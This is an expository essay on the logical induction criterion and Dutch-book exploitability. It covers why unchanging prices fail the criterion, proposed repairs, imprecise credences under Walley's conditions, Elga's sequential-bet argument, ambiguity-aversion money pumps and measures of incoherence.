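A logical inductor's prices converge, and it trusts its later prices more than its earlier ones. But an agent that posted the limiting prices from the first day and never changed them would be exploitable under the logical induction criterion, even though those prices are coherent and every theorem is priced at exactly $1. An agent that posts absurd prices for a million days can still satisfy the criterion.

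### Prices that never change

*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a 2018 post by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, proves that unchanging prices always fail the criterion. If the prices are incoherent, a trader can repeat the same Dutch book every day. Suppose instead that they are coherent, and consider an endless series of coin tosses about which the deductive process never releases anything. The first *m* tosses have 2^*m* possible results. Exactly one of the sentences describing those results is true, so their prices add up to 1. At least one of them therefore costs no more than 2^(−*m*), and a dollar buys at least 2^*m* tickets on it.

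| Tosses described | Possible results | Price of the cheapest ticket | Gain on $1 if that result is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | at most 1/2 | at least $1 |
| 2 | 4 | at most 1/4 | at least $3 |
| 5 | 32 | at most 1/32 | at least $31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | at most 1/1,024 | at least $1,023 |

The trader goes through all these sentences in order, one per day. Each day it sells the tickets it bought the day before and spends $1 on tickets for the next sentence. Since the prices never change, it always gets its dollar back, so it never has more than $1 at stake. The sentences about the first ten tosses come up between day 1,023 and day 2,046. On at least one of those days, the trader holds 1,024 tickets or more, and there is a plausible world in which it is at least $1,023 ahead. The possible gains are larger for longer series of tosses. The trader's value is bounded below but not above, so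 the trader exploits the prices.

A dollar would buy infinitely many tickets if they were free, so the trader buys at most 2*n* on day *n*. This limit keeps the trader's orders continuous and always allows enough tickets for the argument.

In arithmetic, undecided sentences can replace the tosses. The post suggested a series of sentences stating that various theories are consistent. A commenter pointed out that some of these sentences imply others, which makes certain combinations impossible, so the cheapest ticket might be on an impossible combination and worth nothing in any consistent world. The commenter's fix is to use a tree of self-referential sentences instead.

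### An agent that loses nothing

The agent in this story receives a dollar each day and hands it back the next. The trader never realizes its gains. Nothing ever settles the tosses, so it never collects on a ticket, and it never sells one for more than it paid. If the department head had returned each payment a day later, nobody would say that he had pumped Mr. S. for money.

This trader fails to exploit a logical inductor because the inductor's prices keep moving. A trader that holds 1,024 tickets loses about 10 cents if their price falls by a hundredth of a cent before it can sell them. Small losses like this can add up without bound, and then the trader no longer exploits the prices, however large its gains on paper. Diffractor suggests that the criterion restricts how prices approach their limit more than it restricts the limit itself. This is hard to reconcile with the informal idea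 of exploitability, since an agent shouldn't become harder to exploit by making its final prices fluctuate.

### Why count gains that nobody collects?

Diffractor distinguishes two requirements within the criterion. The first forbids arbitrage, in which a trader gains in every plausible world. The second, which is the only one that depends on paper gains, forbids the agent from pricing any possibility so low that a trader could buy it and have unlimited winnings in some plausible world.

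Without the second requirement, an agent could price an undecided sentence at zero and its negation at $1 forever, and nobody would ever collect any money from it. Garrabrant and colleagues use paper gains to rule out such dogmatism and a subtler kind that involves infinitely many sentences. The standard axioms of set theory form an infinite list. If an agent gave each axiom an independent probability of 1/2, the first *n* would all be true with probability 2^(−*n*), and the whole theory would have probability zero. In a logical inductor, for any consistent list of axioms that a program can generate, the limiting price of "the first *n* axioms are all true" stays above some positive number that doesn't depend on *n*.

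This matters if the agent later adopts the axioms. It can then divide its price for "A and the axioms" by its price for the axioms, as in ordinary conditioning. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the resulting prices satisfy the criterion for the enlarged theory. Their proof requires the price of the axioms to stay above some fixed positive number, since the division could otherwise fail.

The requirement also excludes an agent that treats the tosses as fair and independent and never changes its mind. This agent prices "the first *n* tosses are all heads" at 2^(−*n*). A trader can buy one ticket on this sentence for each *n*, spending less than $1 in total. In the world where every toss lands heads, each ticket is worth $1, so the trader's winnings there have no limit.

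Treating a coin as fair seems reasonable, and the trader will never collect. But if someone did reveal the tosses, and the first thousand were all heads, the agent would still give the next toss an even chance of landing tails after conditioning on them. A logical inductor's limiting prices give some probability to every pattern that a program can generate, so they would have shifted strongly toward heads. The objection to the fair-coin agent is that it would learn badly from evidence it may never get, which is a different fault from being easy to exploit for money.

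This defence of paper gains also doesn't explain why the limiting prices of a logical inductor should fail the criterion. Those prices are already coherent and give every computable pattern a positive probability, but the trader that resells its tickets every day still exploits them.

### Two possible repairs

*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* proposes two ways to weaken the definition of exploitation. One is to count a trader's unlimited gains only if they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability under some suitable measure. The idea is that nobody should have to guard against a world that no program could describe. If a program can generate a series of tosses, a logical inductor's limiting price for its first *m* tosses never falls below some positive number. If that number is 1/1,000, a dollar buys at most 1,000 tickets, and the trader's gain in that world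 never exceeds $999.

But this repair doesn't stop the reselling trader, because the trader eventually holds tickets on every sentence. Suppose the prices are those of a fair coin. In any world, exactly one of its sentences about the first *m* tosses is true, and the trader is 2^*m* − 1 dollars ahead on the day it holds tickets on that sentence. Its gains are therefore unlimited in every world, and the set of all worlds has probability 1.

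The limiting prices of a logical inductor have the same problem. Garrabrant and colleagues show that these prices give every finite series of results at least a fixed fraction of the probability Solomonoff's method gives it, which is itself at least a fixed fraction of the series' fair-coin probability. The limiting prices can give positive probability to only countably many individual infinite series, and under a fair coin those have a total probability of zero. All the other series together must therefore have positive probability under the limiting prices, and the reselling trader's gains are unlimited in every one of them.

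The other repair requires the trader's value in some world to tend to infinity, not just to reach higher and higher peaks. This does stop the reselling trader. With fair-coin prices, it is $1 down in any given world on all but one of the days from 1,023 to 2,046, because it holds worthless tickets.

However, the reply in the post's comments sketches a trader that defeats this repair by keeping its tickets. It looks for a sentence priced at 1/2 or less, then one at 1/4 or less, then one at 1/8 or less, and so on, where each sentence implies the ones before it. It buys one ticket on each, so it spends at most $1. In a world where all the sentences are true, its value keeps rising and never falls back. If one of its choices turns out to be too expensive, it can sell the affected tickets for what it paid, because the prices don't change. The continuity rule prevents it from reacting sharply to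 a price, but it can use finer and finer tests until it settles on suitable sentences. The reply describes the remaining details as routine.

Each repair therefore stops one of the two traders. For an agent with fair-coin prices, the results are as follows.

| What counts as exploitation, given limited losses | Trader that resells every day | Trader that keeps tickets on "all heads" |
|---|---|---|
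| Unlimited gains in plausible worlds (the original definition) | Exploits | Exploits |
| Unlimited gains in a set of worlds with positive probability | Exploits | Does not |
| Value tends to infinity in some world | Does not | Exploits |
| Value tends to infinity in a set of worlds with positive probability | Does not | Does not |

If both repairs are combined, no trader can exploit coherent, unchanging prices that also supply the probabilities of the worlds. Suppose a trader could never lose more than $1, and its value tended to infinity in a set of worlds with probability 1/100. On some day, it would be more than $1,000 ahead in worlds with a total probability of at least 1/200. These worlds would add at least $5 to its expected gain, and the others could subtract at most $1, so its expected gain would be at least $4. But every trade at coherent prices has an expected gain of zero, so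 no such trader exists. The same reasoning works for any positive probability.

However, this solution lets the agent's own opinions determine which gains count. An agent that prices an undecided sentence at zero cannot be exploited by anyone who bets on it, because the agent assigns probability zero to the worlds in which the bet wins. The combined repair therefore permits the dogmatism that the original definition excluded.

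### Requiring traders to make the money

Abram Demski, who worked with Garrabrant on the problem before this criterion existed, has described another weakening. Under his weak criterion, a trader exploits the prices only if it actually makes the money. He reports that unchanging prices can satisfy this criterion, as can the limiting prices of a logical inductor. He also reports a theorem, whose proof he credits mostly to Sam Eisenstat, that the weak and original (or strong) criteria agree whenever the prices are computable. For arithmetic, the limiting prices are not computable, because a program that computed them could be used to decide which sentences are theorems. They could therefore satisfy the weak criterion while failing the strong one.

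Elsewhere Demski states the result in terms of universal methods. A method of setting prices is universal if it satisfies the criterion for every deductive process. In this version, every universal method that satisfies the weak criterion also satisfies the strong one. Demski thinks universality is what makes logical induction interesting, since a method that works for only one deductive process may have that process's conclusions built into it.

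This work is unpublished. Demski has not given an exact definition of the weak criterion or the proof, and he calls his summary of the theorem rough, so it's worth checking whether his reports are consistent with the reply to Diffractor.

The weak criterion can't be the same as requiring a trader's value to tend to infinity in some world, because the reply's trader shows that all unchanging prices fail that test. But the reply's trader never makes money in the ordinary sense, because its sentences remain undecided and it can sell its tickets only for what it paid. On one natural reading, a trader has made money only if it is ahead in every world that is still plausible. No trader can do this against coherent, unchanging prices, since each trade has an expected gain of zero. On this reading, Demski's claim about unchanging prices is consistent with the reply.

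The claim about computable prices is harder to reconcile with the fair-coin example. The fair-coin prices are easy to compute but fail the strong criterion because of the trader who bets on all heads. If only guaranteed gains count, they satisfy the weak criterion, so the two criteria disagree about a computable set of prices. Either the weak criterion counts some gains that are not guaranteed, or the theorem applies only to universal methods.

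This example is not a counterexample to the universal version. If a deductive process reveals one toss a day, all of them heads, and the agent still charges 50 cents for a ticket on heads each day, a trader can buy a ticket before each toss and is guaranteed to make 50 cents a day. More generally, any undecided sentence could be an axiom in one deductive process and its negation an axiom in another. Prices that don't depend on what the deductive process releases must be wrong about the sentence in at least one of them, so no method with unchanging prices can be universal, even by the weak criterion.

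If Demski's universal result is correct, the weak criterion matches the informal idea better without admitting any new general method of setting prices. The reselling trader would no longer count as an exploiter, and agents that have to learn from whatever they are told would still need to meet the strong criterion.

### A million bad days

The strong criterion is far more lenient about money that a bookie actually collects. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days still leaves a logical inductor. In their example, the agent prices every sentence at zero on day 23, but the theorem also covers an agent that does this for its first million days. A trader who bought one ticket a day on "1 + 1 = 2" would make $1 million in that time, and one who bought a billion a day would make a billion times as much. Neither trader's winnings count as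 exploitation, because they are finite.

To prove the theorem, suppose that some trader exploits the altered prices. A second trader can place the same orders against the original prices by treating the early prices as if they had been the altered ones. After the last altered day, the two traders make identical trades at identical prices, so their values never differ by more than a fixed amount. The second trader therefore exploits the original prices, which is impossible because those prices belong to a logical inductor.

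Nobody can therefore tell from a finite record of prices whether an agent satisfies the criterion. A bettor who prices heads and not-heads at 1/3 each might still be a logical inductor whose prices are incoherent that day. In the classical theory, that one day's prices are enough to show that the bettor is exploitable, and Vovk's Sceptic can accumulate evidence against a forecaster with every trade.

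The criterion allows some prices that are open to very simple Dutch books. Garrabrant and colleagues mention a logical inductor that, on day 17, has not yet learned how "and" works for two particular sentences, A and B. It prices B at 1 cent and "A and B" at 12 cents. Dividing the second price by the first would give A a conditional probability of 1,200% given B. A bookie could buy the ticket on B from the agent, sell it the ticket on "A and B", and make at least 11 cents whatever happens.

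One clear benefit of this leniency is that the agent can recover from unjustified certainty. An agent that updates only by conditioning can never lower a credence of 1. A logical inductor might be certain for a day that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four, but it will eventually correct its price for this claim. Jeffrey's radical probabilism also permits such recovery but doesn't guarantee it.

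The criterion sets no deadline for correcting such errors. We can, however, limit the losses of the logical inductor that Garrabrant and colleagues construct. Its combined trader always gains less than $1, and the copies of individual traders within it can lose at most $2 between them. The copy of trader *k* with a budget of *b* dollars has a weight of 2^(−*k*−*b*), so its winnings before weighting must stay below 3 × 2^(*k*+*b*) dollars. For the tenth trader on the list with a budget of $1, the limit is $6,144. For the hundredth, it is about 8 × 10^30 dollars, which is more than all the money in the world. The guarantee of finite losses therefore means little in practice for traders late in the list. Other logical inductors need not obey even this limit, because a logical inductor still meets the criterion if we change its prices on any finite number of days.

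### Bookies with more computing time

The criterion allows unlimited losses if the bookie needs more than polynomial time to find his bets. Suppose that a logical inductor charges about 10 cents for "this digit is a 7" for one remote digit of π after another, and that a bookie can calculate each digit first. He gains 90 cents by buying a ticket when the digit is a 7, and 10 cents by selling one when it isn't. About a tenth of the digits are 7s, so he makes an average of

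0.1 × $0.90 + 0.9 × $0.10 = $0.18

per digit, and he never loses. If he waits for each ticket to settle before trading again, he never has more than about 90 cents at stake, even in the worlds that the deductive process has not yet ruled out. His strategy has limited losses and unlimited gains, and only the time he needs for his calculations keeps it from counting as exploitation.

A sensible person who lost every bet to the same bookie would soon refuse to deal with him, or would raise the price whenever he wanted to buy. Under the definition, a logical inductor can do neither. It must post its prices before the bookie chooses his side, then trade with anyone at those prices. It learns from the bookie's orders only if the deductive process reports them. Some of this loss therefore comes from the betting arrangement rather than the agent's beliefs. Ten cents may be the right price for someone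 who can't calculate the digit and doesn't know which side the bookie wants.

The criterion is right to consider traders one at a time, because slow bookies cannot take unlimited money from the agent by working as a crowd. A program with "7" written into it as its guess for one particular digit needs almost no computing time, and it makes 90 cents if the guess is right. Other programs could do the same for every later digit. But for each program with the right digit written into it, nine others have a wrong one and lose 10 cents each, so the ten together break even. Someone could profit from them only by knowing which one to back, and that takes as much calculation as finding the digit.

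Zollman and Dorst proposed that a bookie should have the same cognitive limits as the agent. The logical induction criterion doesn't quite follow this rule, because a logical inductor for arithmetic must use more computing time than the traders are allowed. A bookie who could run the agent's own program would profit by betting on sentences about its prices, so a definition that followed the rule exactly would make every program that prices such sentences exploitable.

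### Can a limited reasoner do better?

Defenders of the criterion can reply that a limited reasoner has to learn logic much as it learns about the world. We don't blame people for losing a few bets before they discover that a coin is biased. An agent that hasn't yet discovered that one sentence implies another is in a similar position. A bookie may take some money from it, but only a limited amount before it learns to avoid that kind of mistake.

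The history of the criterion fits this defence. In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant recalls that he was looking for a single method that would have coherent beliefs in the limit and also pass what he called the Benford test, which was to assign the right probabilities to sentences whose truth looks random to any fast program. For example, the method should learn to assign a probability of about 30% to the claim that a certain kind of enormous number starts with a 1. In February 2016 he noticed that both requirements were special cases of one condition, that no gambler with finite starting wealth can reach infinite returns. Both requirements concern the long run, so it isn't surprising that a condition designed to unify them doesn't constrain beliefs on any particular day.

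Some losses are unavoidable because no computable agent is logically omniscient, but this defence justifies only losses that result from the agent's ignorance. Limited computing time does not explain the loss of the agent that priced everything at zero. On day 23, that agent might already have had a proof of "1 + 1 = 2" for two weeks.

An agent can also meet a stricter standard, which requires it to satisfy the logical induction criterion and to post prices each day that are safe from any Dutch book based on what the deductive process has already released. A small change to the construction of Garrabrant and colleagues is enough. Their rule for adjusting prices to the trader's orders keeps each price between 0 and 1. The changed rule would instead move from the adjusted list of prices to the nearest list that is a weighted average of plausible worlds. Any such average is coherent with everything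 released so far.

The new rule is continuous and maps the set of these averages into itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader can't gain in any plausible world. If it could, moving the prices slightly toward that world would bring them closer to the adjusted list, so they could not have been the nearest average to it. The agent can again post fractions close enough to this unchanged list, and the rest of the proof is the same as before.

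Avoiding sure losses takes a great deal of computation, because the agent must work out which combinations of truth values are plausible for all the sentences traded that day. A reasoner with little time might not manage it. But a logical inductor has no time limit, so the original criterion allows it to suffer sure losses that it could have avoided.

The stricter standard rules out the zero prices on day 23 and the 11-cent book on day 17, but it allows early prices that are coherent and foolish. An agent could charge 99 cents for "this digit of π is a 7" and a ninth of a cent for each of the other nine possibilities, and do so for every remote digit until day one million.

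## Avoiding sure loss and still paying for nothing: imprecise beliefs

Every agent so far has posted a single price for each ticket and been willing to buy or sell at it, however little evidence it had. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. You have no statistics on how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, and 54% seems no better an answer than 18% or 91%. Many philosophers and statisticians would instead describe your opinion with a range, such as 10% to 80%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares an agent with such an imprecise credence to a committee whose members each have precise credences and update them by conditioning, but disagree with each other.

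De Finetti assumed that anyone who won't buy a ticket at a given price is willing to sell it at that price. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, C. A. B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and Peter Walley later built a full theory of betting without it.

### Two prices instead of one

Suppose an agent's credence in toothpaste ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. It will buy a $1 ticket on toothpaste for up to 10 cents and sell one for 80 cents or more. For a ticket on "not toothpaste", the corresponding prices are 20 and 90 cents. At prices in between, it is undecided.

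A bookie can't make a Dutch book against an agent with these prices. If he sells the agent one ticket of each kind, he collects 30 cents and pays out $1. If he buys one of each, he pays $1.70 and collects $1. If he buys a toothpaste ticket and sells it back, he pays 80 cents and gets 10. He loses 70 cents in each case. The coin bettor who priced heads and not-heads at 1/3 each would also be safe if it bought at 1/3 but sold only at 2/3.

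Walley's condition of avoiding sure loss makes this idea general. A gamble *f* brings a gain or loss of *f*(ω) in each possible outcome ω, and B(*f*) is the agent's buying price for it, the limit of what it will pay. Selling a ticket counts as buying a gamble that loses $1 if the ticket wins. As Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2018), in *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss*, state the condition, an agent avoids sure loss if, for every finite list of gambles *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ that it has priced and all stakes λ₁, …, λₙ of zero or more,

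max over ω of [λ₁(*f*₁(ω) − B(*f*₁)) + … + λₙ(*f*ₙ(ω) − B(*f*ₙ))] ≥ 0.

In words, every package of purchases at the agent's buying prices must at least break even in some outcome. With finitely many gambles and outcomes, an agent meets this condition exactly when at least one probability function gives every gamble it accepts an expected gain of zero or more. For the toothpaste agent, any credence from 0.1 to 0.8 does this. If such a function exists, the agent is safe from sure loss for the same reason as an agent with coherent single prices. If none exists, a theorem of linear programming guarantees that some package loses in every outcome.

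The condition is easy to meet, since an agent can do so by refusing every bet. *Convex Imprecise Previsions* points out that it doesn't even require an agent to value a gamble at least as highly as its worst payoff. An agent could refuse to pay more than 50 cents for a ticket that is certain to pay $1 and still meet the condition.

Walley's stronger condition, coherence, excludes such prices. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2009) lists *accepting sure gains* among the requirements for coherence. A coherent agent's buying price for a combination of gambles must also be at least the sum of its buying prices for the separate gambles. If it will pay 30 cents for a ticket on one horse and 30 cents for a ticket on another in the same race, it must be willing to pay at least 60 cents for a ticket on either of them winning. The counterpart of the Dutch book theorem is that an agent is coherent in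 Walley's sense exactly when there is a set of probability functions such that its buying price for each gamble is the gamble's lowest expected value across the set.

Both conditions cover only the trades the agent is committed to making. Suppose that when a ticket's price falls between the agent's two prices, the agent may act on any probability in its range. It may then pay 70 cents for a toothpaste ticket, which is a good deal if the probability of toothpaste is 0.8, and 80 cents for a "not toothpaste" ticket, which is a good deal if that probability is 0.1. Exactly one of the tickets will pay $1, so the agent has paid $1.50 for $1. Whether it avoids a sure loss therefore depends on how it chooses when a trade is good under some probabilities in its range and bad under others.

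### A certain gain, refused in two steps

Elga argues that no rule for making such choices is satisfactory. He tells the agent about two bets, then offers them in quick succession. Bet A loses $10 if the next object is toothpaste and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if it is toothpaste and loses $10 otherwise.

| Bets accepted | Toothpaste | Not toothpaste | Expected gain, for credences from 0.1 to 0.8 |
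|---|---|---|---|
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | $5 |
| A only | −$10 | +$15 | −$5 to $12.50 |
| B only | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 to $10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with a single credence *x* in toothpaste expects to gain 15 − 25*x* from Bet A and 25*x* − 10 from Bet B. It accepts A if *x* is below 0.6 and B if *x* is above 0.4, so it always accepts at least one. An agent with the whole range expects each bet to gain money under some of its probabilities and lose money under others, so it seems free to refuse either. But then it may refuse both and get nothing, even though accepting both would have made it $5 for certain. If the bookie had offered the two bets as a single package, a coherent agent would have had to accept.

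This is hard to call exploitation, because the bookie makes no profit. He only avoids the $5 loss he would have taken if the agent had accepted both bets. In ordinary speech, someone who walks past a $5 bill is foolish, but nobody has taken advantage of them.

However, whether the agent misses a gain or takes a loss depends on what it owns at the start. Suppose it already owns both bets, which together guarantee it $5. The bookie asks it to give him Bet A for nothing. If the probability of toothpaste is 0.8, Bet B alone is worth $10, so the agent may agree. He then asks for Bet B, which is worth −$7.50 if the probability is 0.1, and the agent may agree again. It ends up with neither bet, as before, but this time it has lost a guaranteed $5 to the bookie.

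A cautious agent trades only when every probability in its range favours the trade. If it owns both bets, it keeps them, because giving up Bet A would cost it $12.50 on average if the probability is 0.1. No series of trades can bring it a sure loss, because it updates each of its probabilities by conditioning, and every trade it makes has a positive expected gain under all of them. But it still refuses both of Elga's bets when the bookie offers them one at a time, so it misses a certain gain even though it is safe from certain losses.

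### Looking ahead and keeping to a plan

Elga admits that he has no further argument for his claim that refusing both bets is irrational. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, points out that the claim doesn't follow from the usual rule against choosing an option that is worse than another in every outcome. The agent never chooses between "both" and "neither", because it decides about Bet A first and Bet B afterwards. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga assumes too much about sequences of choices, and that his reasoning would also show that no two goods are ever incommensurable. This is a good reply on behalf of someone torn between two careers, but it is less convincing for Elga's agent, who cares only about money and knows from the start that one plan will leave it $5 better off than another.

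Other defenders of imprecise credences accept Elga's verdict and offer a rule consistent with it, maximin, which tells an agent to choose the option whose lowest expected gain is highest. An agent following maximin would reject either bet if it were offered alone. But Sahlin and Weirich defend the rule against Elga in *Unsharp sharpness*, and Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works through the calculation for an agent that looks ahead. If the agent has accepted Bet A, accepting Bet B guarantees it $5, while refusing B has a lowest expected gain of −$5, so it will accept B. If it has refused A, it will also refuse B. When deciding on A, the agent is therefore choosing between $5 and nothing, so it accepts. Elga (2012) concedes the point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, but notes that maximin sometimes requires an agent to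 pay to avoid receiving relevant information.

Mahtani objects that people with imprecise credences can't predict their own choices in this way. Someone who has no firm opinion on whether it will rain in London on a distant New Year's Day might pay 45 cents for a $1 ticket on rain or might refuse, depending on her mood. So when she considers Bet A, she doesn't know whether she will take Bet B. The objection describes people well, but it doesn't show that an agent who reliably follows maximin would refuse both bets.

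An agent that can't predict its choices might still plan them. After refusing Bet A, it could plan to accept Bet B and then do so. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. If she has refused Bet A, her plan requires her to accept Bet B, but if nobody had offered her Bet A, she could have refused Bet B, even though the money at stake in it is the same in both cases. Elga thinks that if breaking her plan costs her nothing, a rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. Defenders of "resolute choice" answer that people who keep to their plans do better at getting what they want.

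Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, considers rules by Sarah Moss, Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud. In different ways, all three tie a series of choices to a single probability function in the agent's set, and no single function favours refusing both of Elga's bets. Bradley objects that this makes the rules too strict. He uses Daniel Ellsberg's example of an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue", because they know the chances for red. The first preference makes sense only if red is more likely than blue, and the second only if red is less likely. The three rules can't justify both choices when they are made in sequence, although making sense of such choices was a main reason for introducing imprecise credences.

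### Paying to keep a ticket

Ellsberg's bettors are ambiguity-averse, meaning that they prefer to bet where the chances are clear. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (forthcoming in the *Journal of Philosophy*) that such agents will pay for what they could have kept for free. Their argument concerns agents with complete preferences, who, given any two options, either prefer one or find them equally good. It therefore applies to the maximin agent but not to an undecided one. For incomplete preferences, they refer to separate arguments by Gustafsson.

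Let H be a proposition about which the agent has clear evidence, such as "this fair coin will land heads", and U one about which its evidence is ambiguous, such as "the next object will be toothpaste". Elga and Gustafsson count the agent as ambiguity-averse if, for some prize,

1. it prefers a bet on H to a bet on U, and
2. it prefers a bet against H to a bet against U.

A patient might have such preferences about a well-studied treatment with a 50% chance of success and two new treatments, exactly one of which would work. If she prefers the well-studied treatment to either new one, she is ambiguity-averse. The argument also holds if H is the ambiguous proposition, but the same preferences are then ambiguity-seeking.

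The main assumption is that once the agent has ruled out some possibilities, what its bets would have paid in them no longer matters. If you learn that the winning number in a lottery is either 5 or 18, you can compare two tickets by looking only at what they pay on 5 and on 18.

Now suppose the agent will learn whether H and U have the same truth value. If they do, a bet on H and a bet on U pay in exactly the same cases, so it will find them equally good. The same is true of the bets against them. If H and U differ, a bet against H pays exactly when a bet on U does, and a bet against U pays exactly when a bet on H does. There are then two possibilities:

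- On learning that they differ, the agent prefers the bet against H to the bet against U. It must then also prefer the bet on U to the bet on H, which reverses its first preference.
- On learning that they differ, it likes the bet against U at least as much as the bet against H. Its second preference has then disappeared or reversed.

Either way, the agent prefers some bet X to another bet Y today, but will like Y at least as much as X whichever answer it gets. A small penalty on X will then make it strictly prefer Y.

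An example shows how much this can cost the maximin agent, which values each option at its lowest expected payoff. Suppose the agent holds a $1 ticket on tails, and the coin toss is independent of what is in the bag. The bookie will announce whether the coin and the bag "match", meaning either heads and toothpaste or tails and something else. He will then offer to exchange the agent's ticket for 1 cent and a $1 ticket on "not toothpaste".

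| | Today | After "match" | After "no match" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket on tails | 50 cents | 20 cents | 10 cents |
| Ticket on "not toothpaste", plus 1 cent | 21 cents | 21 cents | 21 cents |

If the bookie announces a match, the coin landed tails exactly if the object is not toothpaste, and the probability of that is at least 0.2. If he announces no match, it landed tails exactly if the object is toothpaste, and the probability of that is at least 0.1. The agent will therefore make the exchange after either announcement. Today it would much rather keep its ticket, so it will pay the bookie up to 29 cents to withdraw the offer. Yet it could keep the ticket for free by letting him make the announcement and then refusing the exchange.

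The agent's credence in tails starts at exactly 0.5 and spreads into a range whichever answer it learns, an effect called dilation. Each probability in its set still satisfies Reflection. If the probability of toothpaste is 0.8, the probability of tails becomes 0.2 after a match and 0.8 after no match, which average 0.5. But under maximin, the agent always judges a ticket by the least favourable probability in its set. For the tails ticket, the least favourable probability of toothpaste is 0.8 after a match and 0.1 after no match, so no single probability is the least favourable after both answers.

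Like the Upfront Money Pump, this pump works on an agent that looks ahead, but it needs a weaker assumption about foresight. Standard backward reasoning has the agent expect to choose rationally even after it has made an irrational choice. Elga and Gustafsson assume only that it chooses rationally as long as it has made no irrational choice so far. Suppose it would be rational not to pay. Then an agent that didn't pay would still choose rationally after the announcement, and would make the exchange. The agent can foresee this and prefers paying to that result, so not paying would be irrational after all. It therefore pays, which ends the pump.

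An agent that doesn't look ahead loses money in a different way. If it has 2 cents and a ticket on "not toothpaste", it will exchange both for the ticket on tails. After the announcement, it will exchange that ticket for 1 cent and a ticket on "not toothpaste". It ends up with the ticket it started with and one cent less.

### Ways to escape

The assumption about ruled-out possibilities is hard to reject. The tails ticket is worth a definite 50 cents today because it pays in one matching case and one non-matching case, and the uncertainty about toothpaste cancels out between them. To keep valuing it at 50 cents after the announcement, the agent would have to count a payoff it knows it can't receive. But the use of small penalties excludes agents for whom ambiguity only breaks ties between otherwise equal bets. Elga and Gustafsson don't count such agents as ambiguity-sensitive, since these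 agents can behave just like people who maximize expected gain.

Completeness is easier to give up, since many defenders of imprecise credences think an agent may reasonably have no preference between two bets. The cautious agent never pays the bookie. After a match, it accepts the exchange, which is then a certain gain of 1 cent, and after no match it keeps its ticket. But its choices depend on what it already owns, so Elga's complaint about Sally also applies to it. It keeps Bet B if it has it and refuses it if it doesn't, although the two possible results are the same in both cases.

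An agent with complete preferences might avoid paying by deciding today to keep the tails ticket whatever the bookie announces, and then sticking to that plan. But after "no match", it would have to turn down something it values at 21 cents to keep something it values at 10. If it cares only about money, it is hard to see why its earlier plan should outweigh that difference. A resolute chooser can answer that its plan was the best one available and cost nothing, but it must then accept that a rational choice may go against its preferences at the time.

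Binding, by contrast, removes the later choice. If the agent could lock its ticket away for free until the bookie had left, it would lose nothing. The bookie's offer to withdraw also binds the agent, but he charges for it, so the pump works when the agent's only way to bind itself costs money. Chandler remarks that rationality can't require the ability to bind oneself, since that ability depends on which options are available.

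Paying for such protection isn't always a sign of a fault. The agent that suspected LSQ in its drink would also have paid to stop someone from selling it tickets on its ability to fly, because it feared what the drug would do to its judgment. The maximin agent instead fears how its own rule will make it respond to a true answer, so it is harder to blame anything but the rule. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that the charge of irrationality also requires showing that suitable agents without such preferences are safe.

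Each of the following agents starts with the range from 0.1 to 0.8, and none is committed to a set of bets that violates Walley's condition.

| How the agent chooses | Elga's two bets | The offer for its tails ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Trades only if every probability favours the trade | Refuses both | Pays nothing |
| May follow any probability at each step | May refuse both | May pay |
| Follows maximin and looks ahead | Accepts both | Pays up to 29 cents |
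| Picks one probability and keeps to it | Accepts at least one | Pays nothing |

Walley's test, avoiding sure loss, is therefore weaker than the test of never paying for what one could keep for free. An agent that fails Walley's test also fails the second test, since it could have refused every bet, but the maximin agent passes Walley's test and still pays. Neither test requires an agent to take every certain gain, and the cautious agent passes both while turning down $5.

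## Measuring how exploitable an agent is

An agent that prices heads and not-heads at 49.9 cents each fails the Dutch book test, just like the agent that prices each at a third of a dollar. Almost anyone who assigns probabilities to a large set of related questions also fails, because people can't keep that many probabilities perfectly consistent. Since the test is pass/fail, it can't be used to tell which of two failing agents is easier to exploit, or whether one of them has improved.

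The size of the guaranteed loss doesn't measure how exploitable an agent is either, because the bookie can double the loss by doubling the stakes. We have to compare the loss with something, such as the amount bet, the money each side must set aside to cover its bets, or the agent's wealth.

### Loss compared with the size of the bets

In *Measures of incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) define an agent's rate of incoherence as the largest guaranteed loss a bookie can inflict, divided by the size of the bets he uses. They measure a single bet by the number of tickets, by the most the agent can lose on it (the agent's escrow), or by the most the bookie can lose on it (the bookie's escrow). For several bets, they either add up the sizes or take the largest.

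The bookie does best against the coin bettor by buying one ticket of each kind, which guarantees him his usual gain of a third of a dollar.

| How to measure a bet | Size of each bet | Rate if we add the sizes | Rate if we take the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tickets | 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Agent's escrow | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Bookie's escrow | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The agent that charges 49.9 cents loses only 0.2 cents on two tickets, so its rate per ticket is 1/1,000 instead of 1/6.

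Schervish and colleagues measure each bet separately, without letting a gain on one ticket offset a loss on another. The coin bettor loses the same amount on the pair however the coin lands, so dividing that loss by the most it could lose on the pair would give a rate of 100%. The agent that charges 49.9 cents would have the same rate.

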